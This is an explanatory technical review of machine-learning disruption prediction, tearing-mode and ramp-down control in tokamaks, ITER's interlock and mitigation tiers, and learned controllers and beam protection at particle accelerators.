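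False alarms are a bigger problem in longer discharges, because the predictor has more chances to be wrong. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, a system that triggers in 5% of healthy 10-second discharges would trigger in 79% of healthy 300-second ones. Koshizuka and Yaguchi therefore also count false alarms per 24 hours of healthy plasma. The softened-label network on DIII-D averaged 238, or about one every six minutes, while ITER's standard scenario is supposed to last more than five minutes.

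The mix of training examples also affects what a network's output means. Liu and colleagues trained with three normal slices for every disruptive one. If a network's output were accurate for that mix, a reading of 90% would mean a risk of only about 21% in data where 1% of slices were disruptive. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but on a new machine they have to guess it.

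### New machines and drifting data

A predictor needs examples of disruptions, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that future reactors would damage themselves before they had supplied enough. One remedy is to train on data from older machines. Zhu and Rea (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, found some support for this on C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST. Disruptions from other machines improved predictions on the remaining one in every combination they tried. Healthy discharges, however, were specific to each machine, which suggests that a new tokamak should at least supply its own examples of normal operation.

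Liu and colleagues tried the harder case of training without any disruptions from the new machine. They trained a network on EAST and tested it on 1,596 discharges from the much smaller J-TEXT, 296 of which disrupted. The network caught 91% of disruptions on EAST with a 10% false alarm rate, but on J-TEXT it raised false alarms in 91% of healthy discharges.

The team then tried to make the network less dependent on EAST. They first trained it on about 18 million unlabelled slices to match magnetic fluctuations with other signals from the same moment. Next, they simulated disruptions in J-TEXT and calculated what its sensors would have measured. These simulated signals were too clean, and adding them made the false alarms worse. For the final version, the team gave the simulated signals the frequency content of real EAST signals but kept the timing of the simulated events.

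| Training method | Detection rate on J-TEXT | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST disruption data only | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| With unlabelled pre-training | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With simulated signals added | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adapted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

Accuracy improved from 50% to 57%, but a predictor that never raised an alarm would have scored 81%, because most of the discharges were healthy. About 26% of the final version's alarms were correct, whereas alarms raised at random would have been correct 19% of the time. The method is currently far too weak to protect a new machine, though it may improve with more simulations, which take a lot of computing.

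Data from the machine itself help, but they go out of date. *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment* (Yang and Zhong, 2025) describes a predictor for HL-3 built with data from the tokamak's first two campaigns. In an offline test on 72 disruptive and 240 healthy discharges, it reached an AUC of 0.940. As operators push a new tokamak towards higher performance, the causes of disruptions change along with the measurements, according to the project's earlier conference abstract, *Implementing deep learning-based disruption predictor in a shifting data environment* (2024). Yang and Zhong conclude that careful data collection and design can overcome both scarce data and drift. The AUC supports their conclusion for ranking discharges, but it doesn't show that a fixed alarm threshold would keep working as the machine changed.

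The threshold probably worked less well on later discharges from EXL-50U. When the team shuffled discharges from different periods and tested the network on those left out of training, the false alarm rate averaged 7.2%. On the 160 later discharges it was 16.5%, while the detection rate hardly changed, from 84.1% to 82.4%. The later test included 109 healthy discharges, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise in false alarms. Shuffling puts discharges from the same week in both the training and test sets, so the network has already trained on plasmas much like those in the test. Testing on later discharges is closer to how operators will use the predictor.

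### Two controllers that act on predicted tearing

Some predictors give warning well before a disruption by forecasting the tearing mode, an instability that often leads to one. In a tearing mode, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect to form islands, and heat leaks out through them. If the islands stop rotating and lock to the wall, the plasma often disrupts. ITER's standard scenario is especially prone to this because its plasma rotates slowly and has a low edge safety factor.

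*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a controller that separates prediction from response. A survival model estimates the probability of a tearing mode within a time the user chooses. Normally, the machine's microwave sources drive current across a broad region away from the plasma's centre. When the probability rises above 10%, the controller redirects the first source to drive current at the surface where the most dangerous islands form, to suppress the mode before it grows. It redirects the second source above 20% and further sources at higher levels.

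A false alarm at 10% does little harm in this design, because the experiment loses only one source's contribution to the broad current. A smoothing filter prevents a single bad reading from moving the mirrors back and forth. The model runs in 0.6 ms, but re-aiming a mirror takes about 100 ms to affect the plasma, so the useful warning time depends far more on the mirror than on the computer.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction differently, to train a controller that was then tested on DIII-D. The team first trained a model on past discharges to predict the plasma's pressure and "tearability" 25 ms ahead. Tearability is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of a tearing mode. The team then used this model as a simulator to train a second network to set the beam power and the shape of the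 plasma's upper half.

In each training step, the program picked a recorded plasma state, the network chose its settings, and the model predicted the result. The reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the normalised pressure, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold. Pressure in the experiments was around 2 on this scale, so the reward fell from about 2 to zero as the prediction crossed the threshold. The network therefore learned to raise the pressure while keeping T below k. During the discharge itself, it chose settings from measured profiles of the plasma's density, temperature, rotation, pressure and safety factor.

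| Control on DIII-D | What happened |
|---|---|
| Conventional, higher pressure | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Tearing at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| Learned, with added microwave heating | Plasma-current control failed at 3.1 s; later disruption |

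The most cautious controller failed even though the model could forecast the instability 300 ms before the disruption. The network commanded less beam power, but the power was already at a fixed minimum, which operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. This limit, which the training had not included, meant the network could respond to the forecast only by changing the plasma's shape.

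Tearability forecasts only the start of a tearing mode, so in the conventional discharge it returned to zero soon after the mode appeared, even though the plasma was about to disrupt. An alarm based on tearability would have to stay on after its first trigger.

### How optimisation can exploit a predictor's errors

Seo and colleagues rewarded low predicted tearability as a substitute for low actual tearability. If the model underestimates the risk of a particular combination of power and shape, that combination gets the full reward, and training makes the network more likely to choose it. This can happen without the network detecting the error or aiming to deceive the model, because training favors whatever scores best.

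A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten available settings all have a true tearability of 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one setting then has a 16% chance of appearing safe. But the chance that at least one of the ten appears safe is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

If a controller picks the setting with the lowest prediction, that prediction will average about 0.45, though the true value is still 0.6. The predictor is badly biased on the selected setting even though it is unbiased over all ten. In practice, similar settings have similar errors, which reduces the number of independent chances of a prediction that is too low, but reinforcement learning searches over far more than ten settings.

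Testing the predictor's accuracy on past discharges would not reveal this problem, because human operators chose those settings without trying to minimise its output. Seo and colleagues checked that their experiments stayed within the range of the training data, which makes large errors less likely. They report no case in which the controller exploited an error, and the two stable discharges are direct evidence that its choices can work. But the risk comes from the design of the reward, and a handful of discharges cannot confirm it or rule it out.

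Some of the other evidence is less independent because it relies on the same model that supplied the reward. By that model's estimates, the network's choices lowered tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases among 1,000 recorded plasma states. The model's later estimate put the k = 0.5 discharge just below its threshold, which leaves little room for error. Changing the measured density by 10% changed the estimate by about 20% on average, enough to turn a tearability of 0.45 into 0.54.

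The predictor used in the reward should therefore not also serve as the controller's safety monitor. If it underestimates a risk, the controller will tend to move towards that risk without triggering the alarm. A separate monitor, with different training data and preferably different sensors, is more likely to detect the error. This monitor must also be kept out of later rounds of training, or the controller will start to optimise against it as well.

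### Disruptions that never happen

If the predictor raises an alarm, the controller acts and the plasma survives, nobody can tell from the record whether a disruption was coming. *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* credits early shutdowns with helping to avoid 32 potential disruptions during one programme, a number that has to be an estimate for the same reason.

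In 1,000 discharges with a base rate of 4%, there would be 40 disruptions if nothing responded to the alarms. The same predictor as before would catch 38 of them and raise 48 false alarms. If a response prevents 90% of the disruptions that the predictor catches, about four disruptions still follow an alarm and two come without one. Anyone who reads the log at face value would conclude that only 4% of alarms were true and that the predictor caught 66% of disruptions, although its real figures are still 44% and 95%.

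Retraining on that log would also teach the new predictor to ignore real warning signs, because the 34 discharges that the response saved contained those signs but would be labelled "healthy". Leaving out the treated discharges avoids the wrong labels but removes most of the informative cases. As protection improves, fewer disruptions remain for training and testing.

Engineers can avoid this problem by running a new predictor in the background without letting it act, as the EAST team did at first. They can also withhold the response to a random sample of alarms and count how many plasmas disrupt. If they did so for one alarm in ten in the example above, they would expect about four disruptions in 1,000 discharges, too few for a precise estimate. A small tokamak can tolerate many such trials, but ITER can't at high current, where each unmitigated disruption shortens the machine's life.

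## Responding to an alarm, from small corrections to forced shutdown

The gentlest responses to an alarm need the most warning. When a tearing mode starts to grow, a small change in heating or plasma shape may be enough to keep the plasma stable. If the mode keeps growing, the control system can lower the plasma's performance until the mode shrinks. If the mode locks to the wall, the system can ramp down the current and end the discharge early. The last resort is disruption mitigation, which deliberately destroys the plasma to spread the damage.

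Strait, Barr and colleagues, in *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*, rank the responses in the same order. They add that a yes-or-no signal about 30 ms before the thermal quench may be enough to trigger mitigation, but an alarm meant to save the discharge must come much earlier and identify the problem, because excessive density and a tearing mode need different remedies.

### How much each response should catch

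*Control Solutions Supporting Disruption Free Operation on DIII-D and EAST* (Barr, Eidietis and colleagues, 2020) sets a percentage goal for each stage on DIII-D. The table applies these percentages to 10,000 disruptions that would happen without intervention.

| Response | Goal (share of disruptions) | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous prevention: stay away from stability limits | more than 99% | more than 9,900 |
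| Avoidance: suppress the problem or lower performance for a time | less than 0.9% | fewer than 90 |
| Emergency shutdown: ramp down quickly under control | less than 0.09% | fewer than 9 |
| Mitigation | less than 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

No tokamak has shown that it can meet these goals, which rely heavily on prevention. If prevention caught 90% of disruptions and the next two stages each caught 90% of the rest, mitigation would have to handle ten cases instead of one. Two years later, in *Proximity-to-Instability Control and Cross-Machine VDE Stability Metrics on DIII-D and KSTAR* (2022), Barr, Humphreys and colleagues wrote only that prevention should stop most disruptions, and called it possibly the least developed stage.

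### Moving away from the limit

DIII-D's main tool for prevention is the proximity controller, the program from the previous section that estimates how fast a vertical error would grow. It leaves the coils to the ordinary controllers and changes the targets that they follow. Below a threshold, the operators' targets pass unchanged. Above it, the program can scale its correction by how far the plasma has moved from the threshold towards the limit:

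(estimate − threshold)/(limit − threshold).

For example, if the threshold is 600 per second and the limit is 800, an estimate of 700 gives one half because it is halfway between them. The program then reduces the plasma's elongation and adjusts the gap between the plasma and the inner wall.

To test the proximity controller, the DIII-D team programmed the plasma's elongation to rise until vertical control failed. *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* reports that these discharges disrupted without the controller. With it, the growth rate of the vertical instability stayed at 300 to 400 per second for more than two seconds, and every plasma lasted until the team switched the program off.

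In later tests with higher thresholds, the plasma survived at up to 850 per second, but at 1,000 the correction came too late to prevent a vertical displacement event. The threshold also needs a margin for error in the estimated rate. On EAST, Barr and colleagues found errors of less than 20%. A 20% underestimate would make a true rate of 850 look like 680, so a threshold of 800 would not trigger in time.

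Measurements on KSTAR suggest that a modest reduction in elongation can greatly enlarge the recoverable set. Experimenters briefly froze the coil currents, let the plasma drift and then tried to bring it back. At an elongation of 2.2, the vertical controller could recover a displacement of only about 0.5 cm, compared with 2.5 cm in earlier plasmas with an elongation of 1.75. The plasmas probably differed in other ways too.

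The same program can raise the minimum beam power to prevent an unintended loss of high confinement, which disturbs the plasma's position and shape. That may conflict with tearing control. In one of the tearing experiments described earlier, the learned controller commanded less beam power than a fixed minimum allowed, and the plasma disrupted. The proximity controller combines the changes meant to address different problems, weighted by importance, but a compromise between opposite changes may solve neither problem. Barr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that rules for sharing actuators were missing.

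Proximity control works by changing the controller's targets, so it would also suit a learned controller that takes targets as inputs, such as the one at TCV. The changed targets would have to stay within the range used in training.

### Lowering performance and handling several faults

When prevention fails, the control system can sometimes respond by reducing performance temporarily. Strait and colleagues describe a TCV discharge in which microwaves controlled the plasma's pressure and current profile. When a tearing mode appeared, the control system reduced the heating power and aimed one microwave beam at the mode. Once the mode was gone, the system raised the power and returned the beam to the centre of the plasma. It re-aimed the beam when another mode appeared.

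This works as long as one problem occurs at a time. For more complicated cases, DIII-D has a supervisory program called the off-normal and fault response system. *Off-normal* events are plasma events, such as tearing modes, that need an unscheduled response, and *faults* are hardware failures. The program is a finite-state machine, so it is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states, such as normal operation, mode suppression or shutdown. Each state has its own rules for which events lead to which other states, so the same alarm can trigger suppression during normal operation but have no effect on a shutdown already under way.

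*Implementing a finite-state off-normal and fault response system for robust disruption avoidance* (Eidietis, Sammuli and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that responds in sequence when one problem causes another, returns to normal operation after a recovery, handles several problems at once, and decides which problem gets an actuator when more than one needs it. PACMAN, by contrast, sends neither command when two conflict. That is a reasonable default for optional heating adjustments, but in an emergency one of the commands usually has to go through.

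In the most complex test on DIII-D, a single discharge went through this sequence without human intervention:

1. A tearing mode appeared, and the system aimed microwaves at it.
2. The plasma became too dense for the microwaves, so the system switched them off to protect the machine.
3. The mode locked, and the system applied a rotating magnetic field to make it turn again.
4. The system pulsed the microwaves in time with the rotation so that they hit the centre of the magnetic island.
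5. The current ramped down safely.

The microwaves were a remedy in the first step, a hazard in the second and a remedy again in the fourth, so a fixed rule linking each alarm to one action would have failed. However, this was a single successful test, and a state machine can respond only to events its designers foresaw. Eidietis (2018) reports in *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System* that the system was running on DIII-D, KSTAR and EAST.

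Learned predictors can supply some of the alarms. On DIII-D, the random forest predictor described earlier has triggered early shutdowns, microwave heating and gas injection through this system. *First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting and Associated Research* (Sabbagh, 2023) reports that a real-time forecasting program on KSTAR triggered shutdowns and actions to avoid or mitigate disruptions.

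### Why a plasma has no harmless off switch

To shut down a tokamak, the control system has to gradually remove the energy in the plasma's heat and current while keeping the plasma stable. Switching off the coils instead would cause a vertical displacement event.

Lowering the current makes this harder in several ways. The Greenwald density limit falls in proportion to the current, but fuel doesn't necessarily leave the plasma as quickly. A plasma at 85% of the limit, like the one in Berger's ITER simulation, would reach the limit after losing 15% of its current if its size and density stayed the same. In a steady 60-second ramp-down, that would take nine seconds. Shrinking the plasma raises the density limit, but it also lowers the edge safety factor, which can set off other instabilities. The remaining current also tends to concentrate in the centre, which makes the plasma's vertical position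 harder to control.

*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that most disruptions in JET's high-performance campaign happened while operators were ending the discharge. In one type of discharge, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%.

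### Emergency shutdowns after a locked mode

An emergency shutdown has to lower the plasma current faster than a planned one, and with a plasma that is already unstable. The DIII-D team studied more than 100 discharges in which a large rotating or locked mode triggered a shutdown. The control system lowered the current by 2 to 3 million amperes per second and kept some beam heating on, a combination that had worked well in planned shutdowns.

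Success depended on how low the current was when the plasma finally collapsed, because magnetic energy rises with the square of the current. To compare machines, the team used the normalised current

I_N = I/(aB),

where I is the plasma current in millions of amperes, a is the minor radius in metres and B is the magnetic field in tesla. ITER has to get from 15 million amperes to below 3 million before a disruption, which corresponds to an I_N of about 0.3. At that current, the magnetic energy is only 4% of its starting value.

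The plasma's shape made a large difference. A diverted plasma has an X-point, while the edge of a limited plasma touches the wall. Both groups in the table started in a diverted shape, and the control system moved one group to a limited shape as soon as it detected a locked mode.

| Shape during shutdown | Reached I_N below 0.5 | Reached I_N below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 74% | 53% |
| Diverted | 26% | 19% |

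*Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* reports that most of the diverted plasmas disrupted at a normalized current above 0.8, which would be about 8.5 million amperes on ITER. According to Strait and colleagues, ITER may be able to tolerate an unmitigated disruption above 8.4 million amperes only once or twice in its lifetime.

Many of these shutdowns took place during experiments that had other purposes, so the two groups may have differed in more than shape, but the gap is large enough that shape probably accounts for much of it. As of 2020, however, ITER planned to keep the plasma diverted whenever the current was above 3 million amperes, because a limited plasma could overheat the wall. The limited shape, which was safer on DIII-D, would therefore be unavailable on ITER for the entire range of currents that an emergency shutdown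 has to cover. Barr and colleagues are studying whether a less elongated plasma would spread the heat enough to make a limited shutdown acceptable.

Diverted shutdowns can work when the plasma is healthy. Strait and colleagues report stable ones on DIII-D and EAST at speeds equivalent to the fastest unplanned soft landing expected on ITER. The difficulty arises when the shutdown starts after a mode has locked, so an alarm before locking is much more useful than one after. Even the limited shutdowns missed the target almost half the time.

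### Ramp-downs designed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can help plan a shutdown without controlling the plasma live. In the TCV study, Wang and colleagues used it to design ramp-down trajectories, which are schedules of target values over time. People then programmed the schedules into the control system by hand, and the learned policy had no connection to the machine during the discharge.

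The team first trained a model on 311 earlier discharges to predict how the plasma behaves during a ramp-down. Only five of those discharges came close to the high-performance conditions of interest. The model combined physical equations with neural networks and could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor. The team then used reinforcement learning to search for schedules of plasma current, elongation, width and beam power that would quickly bring the plasma to 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kJ. The reward penalised crossing limits on density, safety factor, pressure and the growth rate of a vertical error.

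Under the original schedule, the plasma had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4 kJ. An early learned schedule also lost the plasma. The training simulations had not included errors in controlling the gap between the plasma and the inner wall, but on TCV a small error in that gap made the vertical instability grow ten times as fast. After the team added random gap errors to the training, a later plasma with similar errors stayed stable, even though it was more elongated.

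On the final day, all four discharges ended below the target current. Two started at 170,000 amperes, 20% above the usual level, and the team had no earlier ramp-down data at that current. One of these two lost beam power and already had a tearing mode when the ramp-down began. The model covered neither condition, but the discharge still ended without a disruption.

The experiment involved only nine discharges, and the team spent two of them fixing an old software problem. The improvement in final current is statistically significant if those two are excluded (p = 0.024) but not if they are included (p = 0.12). The improvement in final energy is significant either way. Wang and colleagues also note that the learned schedules were fairly simple, so an expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the fast simulator.

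A schedule is easier to check than a network because engineers can run it through a more detailed simulator before the discharge. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) proposed preparing a library of schedules for SPARC, each for different plasma conditions. Their policy takes the safety limits as an input, so operators can change a limit and get a new schedule in seconds without retraining.

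However, a fixed schedule can't react to changes in the plasma. In a more detailed simulation of SPARC, one fixed schedule clearly exceeded the limit on internal inductance near the end, while the learned policy, which received the plasma's state at each step, exceeded it only slightly. The schedule came from a different optimisation method, so the comparison is not exact. ITER's designers have planned a compromise, in which the control system keeps updating a shutdown schedule during the discharge so that a suitable one is always ready.

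### What mitigation costs

If the controlled shutdown fails or there is no time for one, ITER will use shattered pellet injection. A gas gun fires a frozen pellet, which breaks into fragments just before it enters the plasma. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025) describes 27 injectors using hydrogen, neon or a mixture of the two. Neon radiates the plasma's energy away, and hydrogen helps prevent runaway electrons.

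The pellets must arrive before the thermal quench to reduce the damage from the plasma's heat. Afterwards that heat has already reached the wall, and the pellets can only reduce the forces, the heating from the remaining magnetic energy and the danger from runaway electrons. The pellet material takes 20 to 30 ms or slightly longer to arrive, so an alarm at the start of the thermal quench comes too late to reduce the main heat load.

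Mitigation also stresses the machine, even when it works. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) states that the current of a 15-million-ampere plasma must die away within 50 to 150 ms. A faster drop induces damaging currents in the surrounding metal, while a slower one gives the plasma time to drift into the wall and drive current through it. Within this window, the current falls 400 to 1,200 times faster than in a 60-second ramp-down. Runaway electrons must carry no more than about 150,000 amperes, or 1% of the original current, though the exact limit depends on where and how they hit the wall.

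A gentler alternative has worked on DIII-D, where researchers used magnetic fields after a thermal quench to create a warm, twisted core in the plasma. Together with added gas, this stretched the current quench to about 100 ms and avoided both runaway electrons and vertical displacement events. It is still unclear whether this would work on ITER.

ITER's disruption mitigation system has not yet been used on a plasma because the tokamak is still being assembled. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine main sections. US ITER's *Disruption Mitigation* (2026) reports that the hardware is still being developed and that prototype injectors are being tested on existing tokamaks.

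### ITER's three tiers

On ITER, different systems will handle different stages of the response. In 2009, Winter, Campbell and colleagues set out three tiers in *Status of the ITER Plasma Control System Conceptual Design*, and the current design keeps them.

| Tier | What it protects | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control system | The discharge, and the machine as a first line of defence | Adjusts the plasma or ramps it down |
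| Interlock system | The machine | Forces a shutdown |
| Safety system | People and the environment | Acts if the other tiers have failed and there is danger |

The plasma control system has the tightest limits. It should correct the plasma or shut it down before the plasma reaches an interlock threshold. If it fails, the interlock acts. The control system can choose between a ramp-down that minimises stress on components and a faster one that puts more stress on them. It can also request mitigation from the interlock. A learned controller on ITER would belong in this tier and have no authority over the other two.

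*Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020), on ITER's website, describes three kinds of interlock hardware, including those used for slow and fast interlocks. Slow interlocks respond in 100 ms to 1 second and run on programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers common in factories. The controllers work in pairs so that one can take over if the other fails, and a failed unit goes to a known safe state. Fast interlocks respond in 100 to 300 ms and handle plasma-related events, such as a loss of heating or a mitigation trigger. They use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task.

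Hardwired interlocks connect sensors and actuators directly, without central coordination. They synchronise the systems that rapidly discharge the superconducting magnets. They can't compare possible responses, but they have fewer parts that can fail and don't depend on software to choose one.

### Deadlines that can only get shorter

An interlock that acts immediately may do more harm than the fault that triggered it if there is enough time for a controlled ramp-down. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such cases that gives the plasma control system a deadline and forces a shutdown if the deadline passes.

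The system has 32 countdown timers, each linked to one protective action. These actions include triggering mitigation, blocking the heating and rapidly discharging certain magnets. Each fault produces one of 42 stop codes, and a table prepared before the discharge gives the deadline that each code sets for each action. If a timer shows c seconds and a new fault sets a deadline of d seconds, the timer becomes

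min(c, d).

A new fault can therefore shorten a deadline but never extend it. The stop codes stay active until the shutdown is complete, meaning the plasma current is gone, the relevant magnets have discharged, and the heating is off and blocked. The next table shows the mitigation timer during a made-up sequence of faults.

| Time in discharge | Event | Timer before | Timer after |
|---|---|---|---|
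| 100 s | Cooling fault, deadline 60 s | not counting | 60 s |
| 120 s | Heating fault, deadline 90 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| 130 s | Magnet fault, deadline 5 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| 135 s | Timer reaches zero | 0 s | mitigation requested |

Each timer starts at 5,000 seconds and counts down only once it is set below 4,000. ITER's longest discharge should last 3,000 seconds, so a timer can't run out unless a fault has lowered it.

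This design gives the plasma control system a limited time to help. A faulty controller may use that time badly, but it can't extend it or block the next step. The deadlines still have to match what a controlled shutdown can achieve. If a 60-second ramp-down starts from 15 million amperes and mitigation fires after 30 seconds, the plasma still carries about 7.5 million amperes. That is much better than starting mitigation at full current, but far above the 3-million-ampere target.

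The main disadvantage is that a false stop code can't be withdrawn and could end the discharge. To reduce this risk, two separate units in different rooms receive the codes, check them for transmission errors and vote on the actions. A wrong entry in the deadline table is harder to catch because both units would follow it. Karkinsky and colleagues plan to base the table on hazard analyses, but the procedures for setting it are still to come. So far the team has built a prototype and tested it on a platform that imitates real operation. ITER will need the finished system when it first tries to run its magnets under plasma control.

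### Who may trigger mitigation

Either the plasma control system or the interlock may decide to trigger mitigation, but only the interlock can fire the injectors. In *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues worked out how the decision could be made, though their concept was not part of ITER's official design at the time.

The plasma control system first checks for an instability or hardware fault that will end the plasma. If it finds one, it estimates whether the disruption would do serious damage. The thermal quench requires mitigation when the plasma stores more than about 25 MJ of heat, and heat loads during the current quench become critical above about 5 million amperes. Above about 8 million amperes, the forces also require mitigation to be highly reliable. If the expected loads are tolerable, the system lets the plasma disrupt. Otherwise, it selects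 injectors that are ready and requests that the interlock fire them. If too few injectors are available to protect the plasma in its present state, the system starts a slow ramp-down before another problem occurs.

The interlock can also act by itself, for example when the plasma current exceeds its maximum, and it takes over if the plasma control system fails. This independence matters because the controller is the problem in the most dangerous cases. If the plasma control system and the interlock each fail to stop a dangerous event in one case out of 100, and their failures are independent, both fail in one case out of 10,000. But if one in ten controller failures also disables the interlock, both fail in about one case out of 1,000, and lowering the interlock's own failure rate would hardly help.

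ITER's pulse-termination system monitors the plasma control system through a heartbeat, similar to that of NSTX-U's protection computer. But a learned controller can send harmful commands on time without interrupting the heartbeat, so the interlock needs its own measurements of the machine and the plasma, and thresholds that the controller can't change.

In the concept of Pautasso and colleagues, the interlock still depends on the plasma control system for an injection scheme, which specifies which injectors to fire and when. The plasma control system sends this scheme regularly, and the interlock uses the latest valid one even when it triggers mitigation itself. In one version of the concept, the plasma control system can send a scheme that fires no injectors because it predicts tolerable loads. If that prediction were wrong, the interlock could correctly trigger mitigation but fire no injectors.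 The other version is safer because it gives the interlock its own information about which plasmas need mitigation. The interlock could also store a default scheme before the discharge, although a fixed scheme would suit some plasmas less well than one updated during the discharge.

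## How accelerators and fission reactors bound learned controllers

ITER's interlock needs an injection scheme because no single action suits every plasma. Particle accelerators and fission reactors have a simpler last resort. An accelerator can steer its beam into a block built to absorb it, and a reactor can drop neutron-absorbing rods into its core. Both keep protection separate from ordinary control, as tokamaks do, but being able to stop quickly changes how much freedom engineers can give a learned controller.

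### The beam dump at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 26.7 km ring. Each beam consists of separate bunches, and its energy is

E = nNEₚ,

where n is the number of bunches, N is the number of protons in each bunch and Eₚ is the energy of one proton. Schmidt, Assmann and colleagues, in *LHC Machine Protection*, put the design figure at 362 MJ per beam, slightly more than the heat in ITER's plasma at full performance and enough to melt about half a tonne of copper. *Decommissioning and Post-Irradiation Examination of the LHC Beam Dumps* (2025) gives up to 539 MJ for the machine's third run.

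The beam may circulate only while it has a permit. Sixteen interlock controllers around the ring each collect up to 14 signals from systems that detect escaping particles, failing magnets and other faults. A signal reads "true" while its system detects no fault, and a controller gives its permit only if all its signals are true. Optical fibres join the controllers in loops. If one controller withdraws its permit, the loop breaks and the beam goes to the dump. A cut cable has the same effect, because the protection system treats a missing signal as a fault.

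Fast "kicker" magnets dump the beam by deflecting it into an exit line that ends in an absorber block, the only part of the LHC that can take the full beam without damage. The kickers need a moment to reach full strength, so they switch on during a gap between bunches. *LHC Beam Interlock System* (Puccio, 2004) sets out the design's timing.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| A protection device detects the fault | more than 10 µs |
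| The interlock passes on the request | up to about 70 µs |
| The kickers wait for the gap | up to 89 µs |
| All the bunches leave the ring | about 89 µs |

The whole sequence takes about 100 to 270 µs, during which the beam goes round the ring at most three times.

The dump can itself malfunction. If the kickers fired while bunches were passing, they would deflect some by only part of the required angle and could send them into the machine. CERN's *LHC MPS Report*, a review of the protection system, found that the unlikely scenarios for losing the whole beam all seemed to involve the kickers, and suggested considering a backup. But the reviewers' greatest concern was configuration management, the task of keeping thousands of protection settings correct as the machine changes operating state.

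Dumping the beam leaves roughly 10 GJ stored in the superconducting magnets. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a September 2008 accident in which an electrical fault during powering tests started an arc and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. A beam dump could not have helped because the danger came from the magnets. A separate system protects them and must start removing their energy within about 10 ms.

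### Learned tuning on working accelerators

Most learned controllers on accelerators tune the machine by changing a few settings, waiting for a measurement of the beam and then changing the settings again. They can work slowly because a badly tuned beam usually gets little worse between changes, whereas an error in a tokamak plasma's vertical position keeps growing.

CERN's Proton Synchrotron, one of the smaller accelerators that prepare beams for the LHC, now routinely uses a learned tuner. The machine splits each incoming bunch into twelve, and the LHC needs the resulting bunches to be nearly identical. The hardest step splits one bunch into three and depends on two phases and one voltage of the radio-frequency system. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes three networks that set these values. One network estimates the phase errors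 from how the bunch evolves and makes a coarse correction. A network trained by reinforcement learning then refines the phases, and another adjusts the voltage.

The team trained all three on about 60,000 simulated combinations of settings. On the real machine, neither the coarse correction nor the reinforcement-learning networks could do the job alone, but the combination could. Operators ran it on demand from 2023, and it has been able to run without them since March 2025. Several limits apply:

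- One step can change a phase by at most 10 degrees and the voltage by at most 2% of its reference value.
- The controller acts only when the difference between bunches exceeds a threshold, and operators can adjust that threshold.
- Operators can switch the controller off.

In a stress test, the team changed the beam intensity and introduced phase and voltage errors. Each time, the difference between bunches exceeded the threshold, and the controller brought it back below the threshold within a few steps. Over three months of supplying beam to the LHC, the controller needed fewer than ten steps per correction and often only one. Wulff and Lasheen still see retraining as a burden and suggest that better measurements might allow a conventional controller to replace the networks.

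Researchers have also let networks learn on live accelerators, and Anzalone (2026) reviews several cases in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*. At AWAKE, a CERN experiment with an electron beam line, a network learned from scratch to correct the beam's path by adjusting eleven settings. This took about 350 trials, or half an hour of beam time. Whenever the network's commands broke an operating limit, the software reset the run. Networks for another AWAKE task needed more steps or failed when the team tried them again weeks or months later, because the machine had drifted.

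At KARA, an electron storage ring in Karlsruhe, a team trained a network on the ring itself to damp sideways oscillations of the beam. The network computes each command in 2.8 µs, and every version the team trained damped the oscillations faster than the commercial controller. The network for ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg, was trained in simulation. It matched the target beam slightly less closely than two experienced operators did, but was about ten times faster.

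Limits on settings work better in a linear accelerator than in a tokamak. A series of individually permitted commands can end a tokamak plasma, but the beam in a linear accelerator depends mainly on the present settings. If engineers have checked the whole permitted range, most sequences of commands within it are safe too, as long as the rest of the machine hasn't changed. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) describes a tuner for a proton accelerator at Los Alamos that may change a phase by 0.05 degrees per step within a total range of 1 degree, and an amplitude by 0.02% per step within a total range of 0.25%.

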